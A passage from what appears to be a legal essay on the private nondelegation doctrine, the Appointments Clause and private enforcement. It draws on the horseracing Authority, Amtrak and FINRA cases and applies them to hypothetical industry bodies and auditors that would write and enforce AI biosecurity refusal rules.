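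The weakness became apparent when the Authority proposed a rule on which horseshoes horses could wear in races. When some commenters objected, the FTC replied, according to Duncan, that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The FTC took comments on the rule and approved it, but no public official had decided whether it was a good rule.

Checking for consistency did have some value. Sauer and colleagues, in their brief for the federal government, point out that in March 2022 the FTC ordered the Authority to modify proposed rules that did not fit the FTC's reading of the statute. But the FTC was checking legality, much like a court, so its review could not help someone who objected that a lawful rule was a bad idea.

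Judges disagreed about whether the FTC had enough control. A federal district court in Kentucky upheld the original statute because the FTC could approve or disapprove each proposal. The Fifth Circuit struck the statute down in November 2022 because the FTC had to accept the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit seems to have had the better argument, since an agency that must approve every lawful proposal has not made the decision the way the coal commission did.

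Congress responded within weeks by copying the missing power almost word for word from the securities statute. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules to ensure that the Authority runs fairly, to bring its rules into line with its governing statute, or to otherwise serve that statute's purposes. In January 2023 the FTC confirmed that it could now make its own policy choices.

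The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended rule-making system. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of the telephone case. The Sixth Circuit upheld the system again in December 2025, and the Fifth did so in June 2026. The Eighth had not ruled again by then. The appeals courts have split over the Authority's enforcement powers, but not over its power to propose rules. Sauer and colleagues relied on that agreement in August 2026 when they asked the Supreme Court not to review the rule-making question.

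The challengers' best remaining argument is that everyone in racing might have to obey a rule the FTC opposes while the agency works to change it. The FTC must still approve a proposal that is consistent with the statute, even if it thinks the proposal is unwise. It can then rewrite the rule, but that normally requires a new round of notice and public comment, which can take months.

Duncan answered that the amendment strengthened the original check, because a proposal must also be consistent with FTC-approved rules, and the FTC now controls the content of those rules. The Sixth Circuit added that the FTC could delay the effective date of all new rules, or hold back a proposal while it prepared its own version. The statute sets no deadline for publishing a proposal, and the sixty days start only on publication.

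These answers show only that the FTC can close the gap. That was enough because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, which claims that a statute is invalid in all its applications and so fails if the statute could operate lawfully in some cases. A trainer whom the Authority punished under a rule that the FTC had opposed from the start would have a narrower and stronger case.

### A working test

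Together, the cases suggest three conditions for letting a private body propose binding rules. No proposal should take effect without an agency decision. The agency should be able to reject a proposal on policy grounds, not only legal ones. It should also be able to rewrite a rule on its own, even after approving it.

| Private role | Does a rule need an agency decision? | Can the agency reject it on policy grounds? | Can the agency rewrite it? | Outcome |
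|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal hours and wages, 1935 statute | No | No | No | Struck down, 1936 |
| Coal prices, 1937 statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Upheld, 1940 |
| Telephone fund projections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Upheld, 2025 |
| Securities rules | Yes | Mainly by rewriting | Yes | Upheld by appeals courts |
| Horseracing rules, 2020 text | Yes | No | Only by interim rule | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit, 2022 |
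| Horseracing rules, amended text | Yes | Mainly by rewriting | Yes | Upheld by appeals courts |

The requirement that the agency make a decision has the firmest support, because the Supreme Court relied on it in both 1940 and 2025. In the horseshoe dispute, the FTC lacked the power to reject a rule on policy grounds. However, the securities and horseracing cases suggest that Congress does not have to give an agency this power at the moment of approval if the agency can change the rule afterwards. A careful drafter would include it anyway, since one extra sentence in the statute would remove the argument about timing.

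It is harder to say whether an agency that can reject any proposal must also be able to rewrite it. Kagan's language suggests that a veto might be enough, since nothing would take effect without the agency's approval. But if only the private body can propose amendments, an agency that comes to regret approving a rule is stuck with it until that body agrees to a change. The two would then share control, and the Sixth Circuit read an earlier appeals court decision about Amtrak to mean that a private body may not hold power equal to an agency's. So it is much safer to give the agency the power to rewrite rules.

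Some of the FCC's other powers appear to be optional, and control over the rules' content seems to matter more than control over the people who draft them. The FCC appoints the telephone company's board, while the FTC cannot remove any of the Authority's directors. Duncan counted that against the Authority when he considered enforcement, but still upheld its rule-making role.

### When the agency cannot judge the proposal

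Suppose Congress copied the amended horseracing statute for the pathogen rule. The industry body would propose the rule and every revision, and a small federal AI office would have sixty days to decide on each proposal and could rewrite the rule at any time. Now suppose the body proposes replacing the fixed list of requests that models must refuse with a minimum score on a test the body designed. A developer could pass only with a filter that it runs on its own servers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model could leave that filter out. The office employs no biologists and has no access to unreleased models. Its staff read the proposal, see nothing wrong and approve it.

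This would probably be lawful under the private nondelegation doctrine, because the office made a decision, could have refused and can still change the rule. It doesn't matter under the telephone decision that the approval came easily, and Kagan's opinion doesn't require an agency to know as much as the private body that advises it.

A developer of open-weight models could argue that the telephone case is different because the FCC had written the rules, and the company applied them to produce numbers that the FCC could check. Here the industry body would choose the test, the passing score and, in effect, which kinds of model could stay on the market. If Kagan's rule depends on the private body making no policy, approval by an office that did not understand the proposal might not be enough. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the horseracing cases. The Authority's proposals on medication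 and track safety involve many policy choices, and two appeals courts upheld its role even after considering the telephone decision.

There is a case for leaving the law there. If the office approves a bad rule, the public knows whom to blame. The Sixth Circuit made this point about the FTC, which must answer for the horseracing rules because it has the final word on them. Assessing a proposal is also usually easier than writing one, and the office doesn't have to find every flaw itself. Open-weight developers would have every reason to explain in their comments how the new test harmed them. The AI office could act on those comments, which the FTC could not do under the original horseracing statute.

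But the office may find its powers hard to use. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules, it would have to give good reasons for a change. The Sixth Circuit considered this a light burden, because an agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one. That is reasonable for horseshoes or riding crops, which an official can learn about fairly quickly. But an official who wants to lower the passing score on a biological misuse test has to explain why the lower score is still safe, and the people best able to judge that may work for the companies that proposed the higher one. Approving the proposal is much easier, because the industry body has already supplied the reasons.

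The consequences of refusal would also push the office toward approval. If it rejects a new edition, the old one stays in force, perhaps with a gap that everyone now knows about, and if it rejects the first edition, there is no rule at all. Few officials would want to explain after an attack that they had turned down the industry's safeguard because they did not fully understand it. The industry body could exploit this by bundling a rule that hurts its rivals with one that the public badly needs. The proper remedy is to let the office rewrite proposals, but that power demands more expertise than any other.

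Formal power is therefore probably enough to make such a statute constitutional, but it gives little assurance that a public official has actually judged the rule. Congress could keep private drafting and still make that judgment more likely by paying for the office to hire biologists and requiring developers to let them test models before release. It could also list what every proposal must include, such as how many dangerous requests still get through and how many legitimate researchers the rule turns away. With that information, an official who could not design a refusal test could still notice that a proposal would block half of all vaccine researchers. The coal statute similarly made the boards and the Commission work from the same cost figures.

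The statute should also say that a proposal is rejected if the office misses its deadline. If silence counted as approval, a proposal could become binding without anyone deciding to approve it. The telephone case would offer little support for that arrangement, because the FCC had already reviewed the figures before its fourteen days began. Urgent changes are more difficult, since a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards may need a response in less than sixty days. If the industry body's emergency rules became binding at once and were reviewed only later, opponents could object that a private body had made law in the meantime. The 2020 horseracing statute handled emergencies more safely by giving the FTC the power to issue interim rules.

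## Whether the rule-writer is private at all

The subordination test applies only to private bodies, and it isn't always obvious which bodies are private. Congress can call a corporation private even if the government owns its shares and the President picks its directors. The leading decision on such bodies is the Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), one stage of a long lawsuit over Amtrak. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the case three times. In 2013 it treated Amtrak as private. After the Supreme Court corrected it, it ruled in 2016 that Amtrak was a government body with too much to gain from its own rules.

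### Standards for late trains

Congress created Amtrak in 1970 to keep passenger trains running. Its trains run mostly on tracks that freight railroads own, and since 1973 the law has given them preference over freight. In 2008, after years of delays, Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, an agency in the Department of Transportation, to write performance standards together. If they did not finish within 180 days, either could ask another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would bind them both.

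They agreed without an arbitrator and issued the standards in May 2010. As Justice Kennedy described them, passenger trains had to be on time 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and year. Delays for which the freight railroad was responsible could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, or 45 minutes on a 500-mile trip. Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible for each delay.

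The freight railroads had to write the standards into their contracts with Amtrak "to the extent practicable". Missing a standard was not itself an offence, but the Board could investigate if trains fell short for two quarters in a row. If it found that a railroad had failed to give passenger trains preference, it could order the railroad to pay damages to Amtrak. Justice Alito later wrote that the standards were "regulatory power", because a railroad that obeyed them greatly reduced its risk of liability. That reasoning could also apply to a safe harbour for AI developers, which would encourage compliance in the same way.

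The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railroads, sued. A district court upheld the scheme because it thought federal agencies and elected officials had enough control over the standards. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2013. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency and must operate for profit, and the judges treated those declarations as settling that Amtrak was private. They held that Congress could not give a private company regulatory power, even jointly with an agency.

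### What made Amtrak governmental

The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2015. Kennedy, writing for eight justices, held that Amtrak acted as a governmental entity when it helped write the standards, regardless of how Congress had labeled it.

He began with ownership and control. The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock, and sat on its nine-member board. The President appointed seven other directors with the Senate's consent, and the executive branch believed the President could dismiss them without giving a reason. Congress also supervised Amtrak, which had to send annual reports to Congress and the President, keep an inspector general and, in any year when it took a subsidy, comply with the Freedom of Information Act. Statutes required it to offer reduced fares to elderly and disabled passengers and to keep a route between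 Louisiana and Florida. It had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies in its first 43 years.

Kennedy also relied on an earlier case about Amtrak, *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995). An artist had sued because Amtrak would not let him install a politically controversial display in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak replied that the First Amendment did not bind it because, under its charter, it was not part of the government. The Court disagreed, because the government could otherwise escape its constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form".

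Under the *Lebron* test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. In the 2015 opinion, Kennedy considered these factors along with funding, day-to-day supervision, transparency and the power to dismiss directors. He did not explain how much weight each carried, or whether a body that failed part of the *Lebron* test could still be governmental. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts have since considered factors beyond the three *Lebron* elements.

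The choice of test made no difference for Amtrak, but it might for the company that administers the telephone subsidy fund. The FCC controls that company closely, so it looks fairly governmental under the fuller list of factors. But Congress did not create it by statute, which counts against governmental status under *Lebron*. The Supreme Court analysed it as a private body in 2025.

### Alito and Thomas

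Two justices wrote separately in 2015 because they thought that calling Amtrak governmental raised new problems.

Alito joined Kennedy's opinion but doubted that Amtrak's leaders met the constitutional requirements for federal officials. The freight railroads had said that the directors took no oath of office, and the government had not replied. Alito was also concerned that the other eight board members chose the ninth, Amtrak's president. The Appointments Clause, in Article II, requires the President to appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a supervisor. Alito thought that someone who could cast the deciding vote on a federal rule could hardly be an inferior officer.

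Justice Alito also saw no good way to uphold the arbitration provision. He wrote that there was "not even a fig leaf of constitutional justification" for giving regulatory power to a private person. A public arbitrator would probably be a principal officer, since nobody could review the decision, so the President would have to appoint one. Alito thought it did not matter that Amtrak and the agency had never used an arbitrator, because Congress had included the threat of arbitration to make them compromise, and they had.

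Thomas agreed only with the result. He thought the question the Court had answered mattered little, because a government body that the Constitution does not authorise to make rules has no more right to make them than a private company. In his view, only Congress may make general rules for private conduct. That view would cast doubt on a large part of federal regulation, and no other justice joined his opinion. Thomas also considered the 1939 tobacco decision worthless as a precedent, because the growers' power to block a rule resembled a veto that the Court had since held to be an exercise of legislative power. If a majority agreed with him, Congress could not let AI developers vote on whether an agency's pathogen rule took effect.

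But Thomas expected the lower courts to apply existing law. He thought that law required them to ask whether the President had enough control over Amtrak, and he wrote that they should start with the powers to appoint and remove its leaders.

### A regulator with revenue to maximise

When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, the freight railroads accepted that Amtrak was governmental but argued that it was biased. Judge Brown (2016) agreed in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*. She reasoned, mainly from *Carter Coal*, that due process forbids Congress to give a self-interested body regulatory authority over its competitors, and that the 2008 statute had done so.

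The government pointed to Amtrak's public duties as evidence that it was not self-interested. Brown answered that ordinary companies also have to obey disability and clean-air laws, and still pursue profit. Congress had told Amtrak to maximise its revenues, and let it pay its officers more than was usual in the industry in years when it took no federal money. Amtrak competed with the freight railroads for track, though not for customers. Stricter standards on delays could force a freight company to reroute its trains or reschedule maintenance to make room for Amtrak's.

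The government's best precedent was a 1979 decision in which the same court let a member of the Federal Trade Commission help make a rule on television advertising to children, although he had already publicly called for limits on such advertising. If regulators may have strong opinions, it is not obvious why they may not have financial interests, since legislators have both. Brown answered that the Constitution restrains legislators in other ways, such as by requiring two chambers to agree, and that those restraints fit administrators badly. An official with firm views may also be pursuing the public good as he sees it, while a company that writes rules for its rivals gains from making those rivals worse off.

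Brown did not say how large a financial interest must be to disqualify a public body. A legal duty to maximise revenue is an extreme case. An agency that charges fees only to cover its costs would be much less likely to be disqualified.

She also held that the arbitrator's appointment would violate the Appointments Clause, because the Board would make it and nobody could review the arbitrator's decision.

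### Cutting out the arbitrator

The district court then threw out the 2010 standards, with both sides' agreement, and struck down the whole process for writing new ones. The government appealed, arguing that removing the arbitration clause would have been enough.

Judge Millett (2018), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, accepted that argument. Without an arbitrator, if Amtrak and the Railroad Administration disagreed, there would be no standards. Amtrak could still make proposals and try to persuade the agency, as interested parties do all the time, but it could not impose anything the agency opposed.

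Judge Tatel dissented. Nobody had ever used the arbitration clause, and he read the 2016 decision as forbidding Amtrak from helping to write the standards at all. Brown's opinion partly supports him, because she wrote that government oversight would not have cured the coal producers' power over their rivals. But she also found the 1940 coal decision inapplicable because an arbitrator could override the Railroad Administration. That reasoning makes sense only if an agency with the final word can cure the problem, so Millett had the better reading, which also fits the Supreme Court's cases.

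The Association of American Railroads asked the Supreme Court to decide whether removing the clause was enough, but the Court did not take the case.

The 2018 ruling left Amtrak and the agency as joint authors, each able to block the other. A private company probably could not have that power, because it would then be the agency's equal rather than its subordinate.

### Two sets of requirements

Congress therefore has to decide whether a rule-writing body should be private or governmental, and then meet the requirements for that choice. If the body is private, a public agency must keep control of its rules. If the body is governmental, it may be able to issue rules itself, but Congress must give it an intelligible principle, and its leaders might be officers of the United States. The Congressional Research Service defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by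 law and exercises significant authority under federal law. A governmental body must also respect free speech, as Amtrak had to in *Lebron*, and this could matter for rules on what an AI model may tell its users.

A change that helps a body meet the requirements for private rule-writers may cause problems under the requirements for government bodies. Suppose the industry body behind the pathogen rule has nine directors, all of whom work for AI companies. Congress could make it more accountable by letting the Secretary of Commerce name three of the nine. But if Congress had created the body by statute and let the Secretary name five, a court might well hold that it was part of the government. The four industry directors would then be voting on federal rules without a valid appointment.

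A rule-writer that counts as part of the government may also face constitutional limits on protecting its members from removal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of public companies, is private under its statute. But Congress created it, the SEC appoints its five members, and both sides in the Supreme Court case *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) agreed that it was part of the government. The SEC could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control, and it struck down the board members' protection.

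*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned whether Congress may restrict the President's power to dismiss members of the FTC. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member, although the statute allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The case bears on private rule-writers because many of them answer to the FTC or a similar commission. The FTC has the final say on horseracing rules, for instance, so the President's control over those rules is only as strong as his control over the FTC.

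An AI statute need not depend on protecting commissioners from dismissal. Congress could give the final decision to an official whom the President may dismiss at will, which is the safest arrangement constitutionally. However, this would put safety rules at risk, because a President could fire an official who refused to weaken the pathogen rule for a favoured company. Congress can limit that danger by writing the most important requirements into the statute, where neither the official nor the President can change them.

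### Whether private directors can be federal officers

Some scholars think a body cannot avoid the Appointments Clause by being private. Volokh argued in *Amici Curiae Brief of Reason Foundation and Goldwater Institute* (2024) that the horseracing Authority's directors are federal officers even if the Authority is private, because they hold continuing positions and use powers that ordinary citizens lack, such as making rules that override state law. If they worked for the government, he argued, nobody would doubt that they were officers. The FTC's supervision might make them inferior officers, but they would still need a valid appointment, and they chose one another instead. Berry, of the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches the same conclusion.

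In his brief, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *My Amicus Cert Petition in the Horseracing Case*, Volokh uses an 1890 customs case to argue that private people can be officers. An importer claimed that a merchant who had appraised his goods was an officer without a proper appointment. The Supreme Court ruled against the importer because the merchant's duties were occasional and temporary. If private people could never be officers, Volokh argues, the Court could simply have said that the merchant did not work for the government. He also cites a 2007 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The Office thought that even a contractor could be an officer in the rare case that he exercised sovereign authority on a continuing basis.

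The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument in its 2026 horseracing decision. Judge Duncan began with the three-part test from *Lebron*, and the Authority met none of its parts. Private parties incorporated the Authority in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, they did so to deal with problems in their own sport, and the government appoints none of its directors. He noted that the Supreme Court's cases on who is an officer concerned people already inside the government. He found that no court since *Lebron* had applied those cases to private actors, and that an appeals court was not free to start doing so.

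The challengers warned that Congress could then hand all executive power to a private corporation and avoid the Appointments Clause. Duncan replied that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this, and in the same opinion he used it to strike down the Authority's enforcement powers.

Duncan's reply is good if the private nondelegation doctrine exists. Volokh denies that it does, and Justice Jackson has doubted it. If they are right and *Lebron* still decides who is subject to the Appointments Clause, a private body with no competitors to harm could exercise a good deal of federal power without being restricted by either the doctrine or the Clause.

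Volokh's argument about timing is stronger than Duncan's, because under Duncan's approach much depends on whether a group's founders filed its incorporation papers before or after Congress acted, and a well-advised industry can easily file first. But an appeals court has to follow *Lebron*, so only the Supreme Court can adopt Volokh's view.

If it did, the effect on private drafting would probably be modest. Volokh would ask how much authority a person exercises, and he wants courts to ignore trivial cases. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that most contractors are not officers because their work usually has no legal effect on others until the government approves it. By that reasoning, members of a body that only recommends a refusal rule to an agency should not count as officers, but they might if the body issues binding interpretations of the rule or decides which developers have broken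 it.

### Three ways to set up an AI rule-writer

Suppose first that five leading AI labs incorporate a consortium in Delaware and choose its board, and Congress later names it in a statute as the author of the pathogen rule. The consortium is almost certainly private under *Lebron*, for the same reasons as the horseracing Authority. It would probably be private on the fuller list too, unless the government also paid for it and directed its work. The consortium may therefore propose the rule, but an agency must decide whether to adopt it. On Millett's reasoning, the agency's review also largely answers the due process objection, because the agency can stop a proposal that serves only the labs. If Volokh is right about private officers, the consortium should have no power beyond making proposals.

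Suppose that Congress charters a non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Corporation, to prevent catastrophic misuse, and that the President appoints seven of its nine directors. The statute calls it private and says that its staff are not federal employees. The corporation meets all three parts of the *Lebron* test, so it would be part of the government for constitutional purposes despite the label. It could issue the pathogen rule without another agency's approval, provided that Congress gave it an intelligible principle. But its voting directors would then be principal officers, and the Senate would have to confirm each of them. If the labs named the other two directors, those two should have no vote. They could still attend meetings and explain what a rule would cost, but nobody could claim that an executive from a rival lab had cast the deciding vote.

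If the corporation supported itself by selling safety tests to developers, it would have a reason to write rules requiring more of its own tests. Private testing firms could then make the same complaint the freight railroads made about Amtrak. Congress could avoid this by funding the corporation directly or forbidding it to sell services that its rules require.

The appointment power must also be permanent. If the President named only the first board and the directors then chose their successors, the corporation would fail the last part of the *Lebron* test and would probably be private. It would then need an agency to supervise it, even though Congress had created it and set its goals.

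The third design is a federal institute in the Department of Commerce, whose director the President appoints and can dismiss. A committee of lab scientists advises it on the pathogen rule. The institute is plainly governmental. The labs can argue as hard as they like for the rule they want without becoming regulators, because they only advise. But Congress would have to give the institute power to make binding rules and enough staff to judge the labs' advice.

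This is the safest of the three designs, but a badly drafted clause for settling disputes could undermine it. The labs might argue that the institute's staff cannot tell when a model has become dangerous enough to need the rule, and ask Congress to send disagreements to an outside panel of biologists. If its decisions were final, the panel would be in much the same position as Amtrak's arbitrator. Private panellists could not hold that power, and public ones would have to be appointed as principal officers. Congress could keep the panel by making its findings advisory and requiring the director to publish reasons for rejecting them.

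## Private enforcement, auditing and certification

Even if a pathogen rule is lawful, someone must check that developers obey it. Private auditors are an obvious choice because they may know how to test a model when an agency does not. But a court that lets a private body propose rules may still refuse to let it enforce them. Federal appeals courts have split over whether the horseracing Authority may enforce the rules it proposes.

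### Why enforcement is a different power

A rule covers a whole industry and officials can read it before it takes effect, whereas enforcement involves many separate decisions about particular companies. Under the pathogen rule, someone has to choose which models to test, demand records from the developer, decide whether a failed test is a breach, and set the penalty. An auditor might test one lab every month and leave a similar lab alone for a year, and careful drafting of the rule would do little to prevent that.

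American courts usually treat such decisions as executive power. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan relied on Supreme Court opinions that describe opening an investigation, issuing a subpoena, seeking penalties and suing to enforce a statute as executive acts. He held that the private nondelegation doctrine applies to executive power as much as to legislative power, so a private body that enforces a federal statute must also be subordinate to an agency.

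American history offers some support for a looser view. In its 2025 horseracing decision, the Sixth Circuit noted that private detectives have served as special policemen and that private lawyers once regularly prosecuted crimes. It thought the important question was whether an agency supervises the private body, not whether the body's work looks like law enforcement. Duncan also asked about supervision, and the two courts mainly disagree about when it has to happen.

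Expulsion and certification are harder to classify. Expelling a firm from an industry punishes it, but also takes away its permission to trade. An auditor who reports that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests is only stating a fact, but if the law forbids release without the auditor's certificate, that finding determines whether the company may sell its product. The horseracing judges did not consider such certificates, so their likely view has to be inferred from what they wrote about searches, fines and lawsuits.

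### The horseracing split

The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, bring charges, impose fines, sue and ban people from the sport. In doping cases it must hand much of this work to a second private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit. By early June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases within the FTC, to decide the matter afresh. The FTC can then review the judge's decision without deferring to the judge or the Authority, and can take new evidence.

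The Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that the FTC's review came too late and struck down the Act's enforcement provisions. Duncan wrote that by the time the FTC looks at a case, the Authority may already have searched an owner's barn, taken his records, charged him and ruled against him. The FTC can cancel a fine but can't undo a search. Penalties also take effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends them.

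He gave examples from the Authority's cases. Three investigators went to a woman's home to serve notice of an alleged doping violation. According to her filing, they interrogated her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She later settled, which ended the agency's review of the case. In another case, a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began. He received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

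Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. In his view, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the speed limit. He objected to the Authority's power to sue for injunctions on the simpler ground that the Act gives the FTC no part in those lawsuits at any stage.

The Authority answered that the FTC could solve the problem by using its power to rewrite the Authority's rules, for instance to make the Authority ask permission before acting. Sauer and colleagues report that the FTC approved such a rule in December 2025, so the Authority now needs the FTC's approval before it issues a subpoena or files a civil enforcement suit.

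The Sixth Circuit had upheld the Act two days before the FTC approved that rule. It reasoned that the FTC's power to impose such limits helped make the Authority subordinate. In its view, the FTC could require the Authority to get approval for every investigation, or order it to drop a misguided one. Duncan disagreed, reasoning that Congress had itself divided the work of enforcement and that an agency may not rewrite a statute by giving itself a veto that Congress left out. He noted that a separate part of the Act, on deceptive practices in selling horses, lets the Authority only recommend that the FTC take action, so Congress evidently knew how to put the FTC in charge when it wanted to.

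The Sixth Circuit has the better argument on investigations and subpoenas. The Act requires the Authority to propose rules on both, and the FTC can modify those rules. Courts also try to read statutes in ways that keep them constitutional. The Sixth Circuit's argument is weaker on lawsuits, because a separate section lets the Authority sue and does not mention the FTC. The court did not finally decide whether that power was valid, partly because the Authority had never used it. The disagreement is therefore somewhat narrower than the opposite results suggest.

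Duncan also rejected a comparison with FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. Only the SEC can bring civil suits under the securities statute. The FTC has no such powers over horseracing. Duncan did not say whether FINRA's role is constitutional.

### A riding crop on video

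Both horseracing cases were facial challenges, so the challengers had to show that the enforcement provisions could never operate lawfully. This explains much of the difference between the two decisions.

In their August 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, Sauer and colleagues defend the Act with a simple example. One of the Authority's rules limits how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides that the jockey broke the rule. An administrative law judge or the FTC then watches the same video and decides afresh, so the Authority has in effect made a recommendation. Nobody has searched a barn or demanded records. If this process is lawful, they argue, the provisions have at least one valid application and the facial challenge fails, even if some of the Authority's searches are unconstitutional. The Sixth Circuit relied on almost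 the same example.

Duncan applied the same standard but found the defect in the statute itself. As he saw it, the challengers were objecting to Congress giving unsupervised power to a private body, not to how the Authority used that power. If Congress may not give power this way, every use of it is invalid, including the mild ones.

This view of facial challenges has some support from the Sixth Circuit, which accepted that officials who were not properly appointed may never exercise power, however modestly they act. The question is whether private enforcement without prior approval is a defect of that kind or does harm only in some cases, as an overbroad search power does.

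The riding-crop example also has a weakness, because penalties are not stayed automatically and the jockey might serve his suspension before anyone at the FTC sees the video. The government can reply that some jockeys will get a stay and that one valid case is enough. That is a good answer to a facial challenge, but it does not help a jockey who has already missed the season.

Three petitions put the enforcement question before the Supreme Court. The docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al.* (2026) records that the challengers who lost in the Sixth Circuit filed the first, No. 25-1325, on 15 May 2026. The Authority and the federal government, which had lost in the Fifth Circuit, filed Nos. 26-199 and 26-201 in August. In a brief filed while all three were pending, Sauer and colleagues urged the Court to hear the two August petitions and hold the earlier one until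 it had decided them. They argued that this would let the Court directly review the only appeals decision that had struck the provisions down.

A Supreme Court ruling might not settle much for AI auditors. If the Court upholds the Act because of cases like the riding crop, it would not have to decide whether a private body may search a company or close it down. If it agrees with Duncan, Congress will have to require prior approval in any statute that lets private auditors use the force of law against developers.

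### Expulsion before review

In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited proceeding for allegedly violating an earlier order. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have put Alpine out of business. The SEC could have reviewed the decision only after the expulsion took effect, when Alpine might have had no clients or staff left. The Sixth Circuit, describing the case, quotes the D.C. Circuit's remark that later review would be an "academic exercise".

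Alpine had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while its lawsuit continues. The court therefore decided only that Alpine was likely to succeed on its claim about expulsion. It stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. It did not halt the proceeding or any lesser sanctions, because Alpine had not shown that these would cause irreparable harm. FINRA can repay a fine if the SEC later cancels it, but a firm that closes after being expelled can't easily reopen.

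A party with a good legal claim can still be denied an injunction because it can wait for a final judgment, so the court's refusal to halt lesser sanctions doesn't mean it found them constitutional. The decision is good authority that a private body needs approval before it closes a firm, but much weaker authority that it may fine one without approval.

Under *Alpine*, it matters how soon an official reviews the private decision and how much of the damage that official can still undo. The Sixth Circuit accepted this approach for future cases. It wrote that if the horseracing Authority forced a company to shut down before the FTC could review the decision, the company could challenge that particular action. Duncan also considered timing, but he did not require as much harm. Under his reasoning, the Authority needed the FTC's approval to search the veterinarian's trailer as well as to ban him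 from practice.

Duncan's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to predict whether a sanction will ruin a company. But an agency that must approve each search and each charge in thousands of cases will either need a large staff or start approving them without much thought. The D.C. Circuit's approach lets officials concentrate on the decisions that do lasting damage, though it leaves people exposed to searches that no later hearing can reverse.

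### A scale of auditor powers

An AI auditor's powers can range from testing models and reporting the results to shutting a model down. The table shows whether, under each court's reasoning, a public official would likely have to approve the auditor's action before it takes effect. These answers are inferences, because the cases concerned racehorses and stockbrokers. The Sixth Circuit's column assumes that an agency has full power to review the auditor and change its rules.

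| Auditor's action | Fifth Circuit | Sixth Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting test results to an agency | No | No | No |
| Demanding records under threat of a penalty | Yes | Probably not in every case | Unclear |
| Fining a developer | Yes | No, if review comes before the fine is final | Unclear |
| Refusing a certificate that the law requires for release | Probably | Only if refusal would close the business | Probably, if refusal would close the business |
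| Halting a model already in use | Yes | Probably, if the halt would close the business | Probably, if review would come too late |

Reports are the safest because the agency decides what to do with them. An auditor that sends its findings to a federal AI office resembles the administrator of the telephone fund. But the report should have no automatic consequence, because if a failing score triggered a fine without any further decision, the auditor would in effect have imposed it.

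A published report raises a harder problem. In the telephone case, the private company's figures had no legal or practical effect until the agency acted, but a developer could lose customers within hours of a public statement that its model helps people make pathogens. Such criticism is not by itself an exercise of governmental power, since any researcher may publish test results. But if a statute appoints the auditor and forces developers to give it access, a developer has a stronger argument that the state is responsible for the damage. Sending the report to the agency first would largely avoid the dispute.

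Auditors will also need access to unreleased models and usage records. A developer might grant this by contract. If the law instead punished a refusal, the auditor's request would look much like a subpoena, and Duncan would require an official to approve it. The agency could probably approve requests in batches, through a yearly plan that named each developer and the records the auditor could demand. A standing permission to inspect anyone at any time would be riskier, because the auditor would again choose the targets.

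Congress probably can't avoid this by making developers sign a consent form. Owners and trainers had to accept the horseracing Authority's rules, including rules on searches, to take part in the sport. Duncan treated that compulsory agreement as an injury that allowed them to sue. The Sixth Circuit left open how far the agreement waived their rights, and whether the government could demand a waiver. A developer that chooses to hire an auditor is in a different position from one that must accept an auditor to stay in business.

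Auditors can put pressure on developers without formal power. Duncan noted that the Authority had threatened a racetrack with sanctions unless it repaired a railing. An auditor could similarly hint that a model would fail unless its developer bought an extra filter. The developer might well comply, and no decision would reach an official for review. Requiring prior approval of formal sanctions does little to prevent this. Requiring auditors to log every demand and send the log to the agency would do more.

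Conflict-of-interest rules can also help a private enforcer survive a due process challenge. In the Fifth Circuit case, the challengers also claimed that the Authority breached due process by letting people in the industry regulate their competitors. They lost partly because the Act closes many of the Authority's positions to people who have a financial interest in racehorses or supply goods or services for them, and to those people's close relatives. An AI statute could likewise exclude auditors who own shares in a developer or sell it safety software.

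### Whether a refused certificate is like an expulsion

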